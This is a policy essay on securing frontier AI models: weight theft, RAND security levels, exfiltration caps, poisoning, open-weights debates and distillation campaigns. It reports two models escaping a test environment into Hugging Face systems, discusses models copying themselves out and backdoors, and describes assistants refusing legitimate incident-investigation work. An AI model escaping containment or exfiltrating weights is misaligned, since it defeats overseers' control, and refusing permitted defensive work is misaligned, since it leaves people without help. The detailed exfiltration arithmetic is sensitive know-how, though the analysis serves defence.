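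Banerjee and Aarne conclude that integrity needs the attention that confidentiality has begun to get. They want developers to secure their training systems, keep auditable records of training data, and examine finished models for hidden behaviour. They also want developers to use "AI control", which means accepting that they may never be certain a model is clean, and monitoring its actions in use to block harmful ones. They ask the government for practice attacks on AI companies, voluntary technical standards, a centre where companies and security agencies can share warnings, and new research programmes. Their proposals are milder than Arnold's, perhaps because so many of the tools do not exist yet.

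### The case against treating models as security assets

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that frontier models matter to national security, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises how governments and companies decide who may use them. Hurel calls the process "securitisation", in which officials recast an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures, and a small circle then settles it without the usual debate. Hurel's examples are Trump's executive order, with its classified threshold, and the export letter to Anthropic ten days later. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out publicly in the AI Act.

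Hurel expects this to hurt the outside evaluators, allies and developers whose help governments need. Evaluators test models for dangerous flaws and need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, but nobody has agreed how much access is enough. Allies that lose access look for other suppliers, often Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Developers have to bargain with the government one at a time, and a company that the Pentagon has just called a supply chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a request for "voluntary" early access. Attention to frontier models can also distract from routine measures that stop many attacks, such as proper login controls, training against phishing, and checks on software suppliers.

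Hurel would keep some restrictions but have governments and companies agree what each level of access means, publish the criteria for it, and limit it in time and scope. Standards bodies are slow, as Hurel admits, so they could start with minimal disclosure rules and add the rest later.

Others shared Hurel's dislike of the June restrictions. Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries had called on the government to lift them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

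Advocates of open weights go further than Hurel, since they want fewer controls on access rather than better-run ones. Their main statement is an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations. The signatories argue that outsiders cannot inspect a closed model and so may not notice when it fails or is breached. If a country relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use, and that a flaw is more likely to be found when many teams can look for it. The signatories admit that a developer cannot recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still think wide access makes a country safer overall, and they ask for more public computing power and shared testing tools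 instead of restrictions.

An incident that same month supports part of this. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's engineers first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. Both refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. The engineers made progress only with a slimmed-down version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

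The last argument for this position is that restrictions do not hold for long. Anthropic at first gave only a small group of defenders access to Mythos, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, two security firms got comparable results within weeks using older open-weight models on the same code. An essay in Just Security argues more generally that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads once developers worldwide are adapting and improving open models.

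Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, led the open letter and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign it. Nvidia gains if more organisations run models on their own chips. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell closed models that compete with Anthropic's.

Amodei's reply on Anthropic's website is the best answer to the letter. He agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and he denies that Anthropic has ever wanted to ban them. But he disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more, because someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. This argument is hard to dismiss, since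 the Hugging Face case comes from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release.

### Dependence on somebody else's model

Companies that rent a closed model depend on its owner, who sets the price, decides which uses to allow and chooses which versions to keep available. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, centred his October 2026 essay "Build or surrender" on this dependence, as *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Mensch thinks Europe already made the mistake of relying on others' technology once, with the internet, and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL and, like Mensch, has a commercial interest in selling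 European AI, agrees. He points out that software companies now spend part of their budget on AI models instead of engineers' pay, and without European models that money goes to the United States.

For governments, the more pressing argument is about security. Europeans had long worried that the United States had a "kill switch" it could use to cut off foreign users. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes the June export order as the first time Washington had in effect used it. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) says that "Europe relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine." In *Dependence Day* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council called for more computing power for European developers, a campaign to attract engineers from abroad, and frontier research in France and Europe.

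Politicians across party lines have taken up the demand, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the right-wing nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). American officials spent years telling Europeans not to depend on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that Brussels is now applying the same logic to the United States.

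Some who fear dependence don't want to build a frontier model. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argues that the gains lie mostly in using frontier AI. An essay in Lawfare proposes a compromise called "AI latency", after the idea that a country can deter enemies by being able to build a nuclear weapon quickly. Europe would keep enough engineers, computing power and industry to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis. This would cost much less than keeping up with OpenAI, but it would not help much at the start of a shutdown.

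In the United States, the same worry is about China. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who each chair a committee in the House of Representatives, are investigating American companies that build products on Chinese models. They started in April 2026 with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi to build its Composer 2 product, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models, and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved providers based in the United States.

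On 31 July the two chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, which had signed the open-weights letter a week earlier. They granted that Chinese models are capable, cheap and easy to adapt, but objected to growing dependence on developers who answer to Chinese law. Their remedy is better American open-weight models, with extra safeguards for sensitive uses (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Moolenaar has taken a harder line on government use. When members of both parties introduced a bill in 2025 to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies, he said that "hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government", according to SecurityWeek.

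*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends more testing and measures to hold back Chinese developers, and rejects both a ban and inaction. It cites government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

The European and American complaints sound alike but concern different risks. A French ministry that uses Claude might lose access to it overnight. Nobody in Beijing could switch off a Chinese open-weight model that DoorDash had already downloaded. The danger there is that the model contains something harmful, which is again the risk of tampering.

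### The facts on which they disagree

Technical evidence will not settle the political part of this dispute, such as how far a European government should trust Washington, but much else in it depends on facts.

The case for state-grade security depends on the assumption that a developer can keep its weights from a determined state if it spends enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not currently withstand the most capable attackers. If better controls could change that within a few years, Nevo's sprint looks worthwhile. Otherwise, governments would do better to prepare for a rival having the model. Guarding the weights also gives only a head start if a rival can distil the model's abilities from its answers, or match them with open models and clever software, though even a few months might be valuable.

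Banerjee and Aarne's case depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs, whether an outsider can get it into training, and how far the damage spreads. A backdoor that disappears when a hospital fine-tunes the model is much less serious than one that survives in every product built on it.

The right response also depends on whether evaluators can find hidden behaviour in a model, or show that it has none. If they can, a government could buy a foreign model and check it. If they cannot, building at home only partly solves the problem, because French and American developers also train their models on the public internet, where anyone can plant data.

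It is still unclear whether treating models as national assets helps at all. The status could bring warnings from intelligence agencies and money for security. It could also make the models more attractive targets, although some strategists argue that rivals would restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If the status mostly brings secrecy, fewer outsiders will be able to examine the models, and hidden tampering will be harder to find.

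## Can developers keep model weights from a hostile state?

On the public evidence, no AI company can currently count on keeping its weights from a state determined to steal them. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably stop most criminals. Designs for much stronger protection exist, but security experts disagree about whether they would work, and the strictest are hard to apply to a model sold to millions of customers.

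### RAND's scale

The usual measure of security is the SL1 to SL5 scale, which Sella Nevo and colleagues introduced in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these.

Many of the 38 attack methods are ordinary computer crime. An attacker might exploit outdated software, trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others are espionage, such as blackmailing an employee, getting an agent hired, or reading the faint signals that electronics give off. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

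A developer has to defend against all of these routes, because even an excellent firewall does not stop an engineer who has taken a bribe. RAND's list also covers only theft and leaves out poisoned training data, so a developer could do well on this scale and still release a corrupted model.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defined each security level as the protection needed to stop the matching class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scale to research secrets.

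| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
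| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what a state can do, because an intelligence agency starts with tools and access it has built up over years. Insiders are in the SL3 row because they already have inside access, although they have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate.

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for keeping weights from a hostile state. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year. A developer at SL3 is therefore exposed to routine state espionage as well as to rare all-out efforts. A $10 million operation also costs far less than developing a model for hundreds of millions.

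RAND also defines its higher security levels in weaker terms. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet. Its interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever do much to obstruct a state's top-priority operation.

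### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The difference is small, since none of these sources places either company at SL4.

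Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. RAND's own benchmark for SL3 calls for giving outside testers the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. A reviewer without those can overlook a strong defence as easily as a weakness.

But by Faisal's account, Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states that string together new zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about). It put both groups "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that it was investing heavily in becoming able to stop them.

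Leaving out sophisticated insiders also casts some doubt on the SL3 rating. RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a senior member of the developer's research team, who could well be sophisticated.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match their warnings about AI. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

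None of this shows that anyone has taken the weights of a closed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, and accounts of the Financial Times story a year later include warnings about theft but no actual case. However, RAND counted one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the best of their time: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

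The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so the victim may not notice. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What intruders and insiders reached in 2026

In April 2026 unauthorised people used Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, through a contractor. Such access is useful to someone who wants help with hacking, but sending requests to a model is very different from having its weights.

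Security firms also got into OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in September that Hacktron had got into OpenAI. In October the start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

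On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A hidden microphone is poorly suited to stealing a terabyte of weights, but it might pick up research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can leak in a brief conversation.

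The Cathedral case is limited evidence that a spy could steal model weights, because salary records and weights are on different systems. But a breach like this could help a spy steal them later. Most thefts of weights would take several steps, and a spy who has read a company's internal messages knows more about who works with the weights. The salary records might also suggest whom to bribe.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

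The easiest way to protect model weights is to limit how many people have access to them. At SL2, RAND recommends keeping the weights on servers, not laptops. At SL3, the developer keeps them in a few central locations, on machines used for nothing else and not shared with other companies, and researchers can no longer make extra copies for themselves.

RAND also suggests limits on how many people can have access to the weights at SL3. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Some interviewees thought the weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

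Most employees do not need access to the model's weights, since they can send text to the model and get text back. Some researchers need more access, and the tools built for them can be risky in ways that are not obvious. For example, someone could copy a model with a trillion weights by calling a function that looks up a single weight a trillion times.

Limiting access to the weights to prevent theft can also make tampering harder to find. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. Some of the people who would look for a hidden backdoor use that kind of software.

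### Two-person approval and vetting

Even with fewer people involved, one of them could be a spy, or a spy could have taken over one of their accounts. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve any change to security-related code. Copying the full weights requires several people, including a senior executive, to agree on the number of copies in advance.

At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change while both employees were asleep.

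*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the top security level. Its authors work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft would use cryptography to enforce two-person approval, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. At least one of the two would need the highest clearance, and nobody would be alone in a room with access to the weights.

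Two-person approval fails if spies recruit both people, if the software has an emergency override, or if a chief executive can order an exception.

Vetting is meant to catch such people earlier. Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five tiers by how close they get to the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. In the top two tiers, investigators also interview the employee and their references. People in the highest tier repeat the checks every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

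A company vetting its staff cannot search an intelligence agency's files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. They leave open whether governments would have to help. Even a perfect background check covers only the past, so it cannot rule out that a foreign service will later threaten an honest employee's family.

Monitoring staff after they are hired helps to a limited extent. RAND cites a US defence department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, which suggests that in most cases nobody had.

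### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world, so a hacker in another country cannot simply log in. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting a developer's whole SL5 operation on such a network. The weights would be held in "weight enclaves", smaller networks within it that are each confined to a single building and run only code that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Researchers could not experiment from a terminal inside an enclave. AI systems could run experiments on confined machines outside it.

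States have crossed air gaps before. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, reached machines that were not on the internet. But stealing a frontier model unnoticed is much harder than planting Stuxnet was, because the thief has to get an enormous file out rather than a small program in.

This asymmetry is a problem for anyone more worried about tampering than theft, because a saboteur may only need to send data into the isolated network. A developer has to let training data in, and some of it may be poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area and screening it there, but they admit that the best screening available is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary.

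Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's facility as a kind of insider threat. That worry has seemed less far-fetched since two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026. Their first version has no measures aimed specifically at such a model, although many of the defences against spies would also apply.

### Capping the data that can leave

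The most distinctive defence uses the size of the weights. If they are large and can leave only through a low-bandwidth connection, even an attacker who has beaten every other control needs a long time to copy them out.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy out the whole file in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 93 days, giving the defenders much more time to notice.

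RAND's suggested caps are far tighter than either. At SL4, the total data leaving the protected machines in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that averages roughly 13 kilobits a second, the speed of a dial-up modem in the early 1990s. The developer should enforce the cap in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more, because an intruder could switch off a software limit. For a server on which approved researchers run their own code, RAND gives the example of a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour.

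But a thief does not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, or half a byte, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take only the rounded weights. Many models also contain separate "experts", parts of the network that handle different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give an attacker dangerous abilities. To be safe, RAND would treat the file as a tenth of its real size or less. The table applies this to the one-terabyte model.

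| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth of the file (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the full file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

Compression therefore makes a loose cap much less useful. At one megabit a second, compressing the file to a tenth of its size cuts the warning time from three months to nine days. A tight cap works better. A patient attacker could still get the compressed file past the 5% limit in two years, but by then the model would be well behind the best ones.

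Stealing weights slowly is more practical with many accounts. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to take the full terabyte, but a state that had secretly taken over all 50 would have a 4-bit copy in ten months. A cap on total output is therefore much more useful than a cap per person, and the total has to include every connection.

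Paying customers are the bigger difficulty, because the model's answers to them also have to leave the building. If 100,000 people use the model at once and each receives about 200 bytes of text a second, the answers total 160 megabits a second. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let an attacker who could disguise weights as answers take out the full terabyte in about 14 hours. Monitoring might catch the disguise, but the cap alone would not prevent the theft. A developer could spread its customers over many sites, each with its own limit, but it would then have to guard a copy of the weights at every site.

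RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about bandwidth caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different systems, since a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour is workable for a research server but not for a popular chatbot.

Capping network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, since a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. At SL4, RAND bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the weights and requires guards on every route in. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow their enclaves to be connected directly, which adds to the risk because the developer has to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. A thief who steals one of these drives still needs the key if the encryption is sound, but that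 assumption has been less safe since OpenAI and Anthropic announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026.

### Encrypted computation

A developer can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the computer can copy them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights inside a sealed area of the hardware, where only approved code can run. The key never leaves that area, and the rest of the machine and its administrators can access only the inputs and outputs.

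RAND's interviewees disagreed about a great deal, but they overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which protects model weights while they are in use, even though the technology was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. It was still incomplete in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues finished their draft. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, so the AI chip cannot protect the weights by itself. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, a serious omission if the attacker is a state that can get someone into the data centre.

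Another unsolved problem is that an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak the weights. Researchers have designed a chip architecture, Ascend-CC, that checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. A developer could instead allow only a small set of operations, after verifying that no combination of them can leak data, but this makes the software harder to write.

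Chip designers have to add these features years before a chip goes on sale. Someone who tampered with the design or manufacturing could install a backdoor in the hardware, which would bypass every other protection in this section.

### Timetable and cost

The SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for contributing, though neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

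SL5 would be expensive and would restrict how developers work. The buildings would follow the rules for rooms in which American officials handle their most sensitive intelligence, with no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, shielding against radio signals, and double doors to control entry. A developer may also have to give up training one model across several sites, because the sites could no longer exchange data fast enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending drives between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative. RAND judged that developers would probably need help from the national security community to implement every SL5 measure.

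Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid the problem of serving paying customers by considering a company whose AI does most of its research, so that its best model earns more through internal work than through public use. Such a company can keep that model on an isolated network and sell a weaker one. If it wants to sell its best model, it must still reconcile narrow connections with many users. RAND's version of SL5 also makes an exception for models in public use, and RAND said that protecting them needed more research.

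SL5 may come too late for the models it is supposed to protect. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, and a remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI may be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. If these forecasts are right, such models could exist before the secure buildings do, and better security in 2029 would not undo the theft of a model in 2027.

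### What would settle the question

The most informative evidence would come from trying to steal a model. A developer could store a decoy file alongside its real weights, with the same size and protection. It could then hire people with experience of state operations, give them an employee's credentials and the system's design, and let them try to get the file out. RAND already recommends attempts to remove the weights as part of SL4.

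If the testers succeeded, the developer would know that its defences were inadequate. It would learn less from their failure, because 20 people working for six months have far fewer resources than the 1,000 people and several years that RAND assumes for a top-priority operation. Repeated failures by well-funded teams would still be much better evidence of security than a rating by reviewers who have not been inside the company.

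Developers could also publish roughly how many people can copy the weights, how many copies exist, and how long it would take to transfer a full copy out over the fastest outbound connection. Outsiders would learn a lot from these figures, and publishing them would not help an attacker much. An independent tester could confirm the figures and keep the details secret. The useful test of the hardware is whether a laboratory with physical access to a running chip can extract weights from it.

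Outsiders would also need to hear about real thefts. In a policy proposal of June 2026, Anthropic defined a "critical safety incident" to include both the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights and malicious changes to them. If developers had to report such incidents, at least confidentially to a government, a lack of publicly known thefts would be stronger evidence of good security than it is now. But developers could report only the thefts they detected. Others might be discovered only if an intelligence agency found an American model running on a foreign government's computers.

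## Does guarding the weights matter if abilities can be copied another way?

A rival can get much of a frontier model's ability without stealing its weights. It can train its own model on the original's answers, acquire the research know-how behind the original, or download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Each of these options makes stolen weights less valuable. But none of them gives a rival the models that developers have not released, and a state would probably want those most.

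### How distillation works

To distil a model, a laboratory first collects a large set of prompts for the skills it wants to copy, such as fixing bugs in real software. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers. It then filters out the bad answers, often by running the code or having another model grade them, and fine-tunes its own student model to reproduce the rest.

Many models work through a problem in writing before they reply. A student model usually learns more from the teacher's written reasoning than from its final answer, because the reasoning shows how to solve the problem. Developers therefore try to hide the full reasoning. Claude, for example, shows users only a summary.

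DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model includes a fairly clean test of distillation. The researchers fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about twenty times larger. When the researchers instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without examples from R1, it solved 47%. Mathematics problems with a single checkable answer are probably a favourable case for distillation.

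A student mostly learns the skills that somebody chose to ask about, but general reasoning carries over to other subjects. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company reports from its own research that distillation can help a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over. (Some of its hidden traits may, which matters to anyone who builds on the student.)

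### The alleged campaigns

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development.

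American developers do not sell to customers in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how some resellers keep copies of their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data.

Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after that period, and R1 had been released in January 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published its weights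 for anyone to download. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as established.

Anthropic published counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to each company. The periods differ, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
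| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of about one every 100 seconds from each account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

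Judging by an earlier count, bans and publicity did little to stop the extraction. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Unless Anthropic later found more exchanges from those weeks, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June.

If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion tokens. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026), that would have cost $7.5 million, and the campaign mostly used cheaper models. Long reasoning transcripts might raise the cost several times over, but it would still be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. The text would also take up about 600 gigabytes, more than a compressed copy of a model with a trillion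 weights. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped the campaign, because the text was sent out as ordinary answers to customers.

Anthropic says it found that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, and the forwarding exposed that footage to Anthropic, an American company.

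### China's reply, and the case that this is normal

China's commerce ministry said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, objected to the regional bans in those companies' terms of service, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Alibaba had not answered a question about the June accusation, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

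The commerce ministry had made a similar argument in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated that statement, pointed out that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that everybody does it (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*).

The second half of that argument is largely true. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled its competitors' models. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic forbids what Alibaba is accused of doing with Claude.

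Nobody has clearly established that distillation is theft. Several AI experts made this point to the White House in July, arguing that a model's output has no copyright (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison quotes, describes distillation as "literally just querying the API" and thinks it is nearly impossible to stop. He would bar American developers from prohibiting it, at least by other American companies. Nathan Lambert, a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, objects less to the copying than to how some Chinese laboratories get around the limits on the service. That distinction seems right, because training on answers one has paid for is at most a breach of contract, while opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud however the answers are used.

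### How much distillation explains

The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Shen reports that Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked in reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Xian is right that no company could do all the training in that time. However, Fable 5 was already on sale before the export letter of 12 June took it offline, and distillation is part of post-training, the last stage of training. Fable's answers could therefore have improved K3 at the end, but they cannot account for most of what it does.

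Anthropic's own evidence on this point is thin. Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes in detail was by Z.ai, which wanted Fable's hacking skills. Z.ai gave up when the safeguards interfered, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

In February, Lambert called the likely effect of the campaigns "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic had then counted only 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek. The count for two weeks in July was 80 times higher, so that judgement may need revising. The investor Kevin Xu had argued in Interconnected that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while those inside technology giants are less desperate. Alibaba is one of those giants, and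 its count fits that theory badly.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company learned from Claude, since one company could learn more from a million well-chosen requests than another does from 100 million. In some of the exchanges, engineers were using Claude to build their own training systems, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

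### Know-how is harder to lock up than a file

A rival could also take the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model faster.

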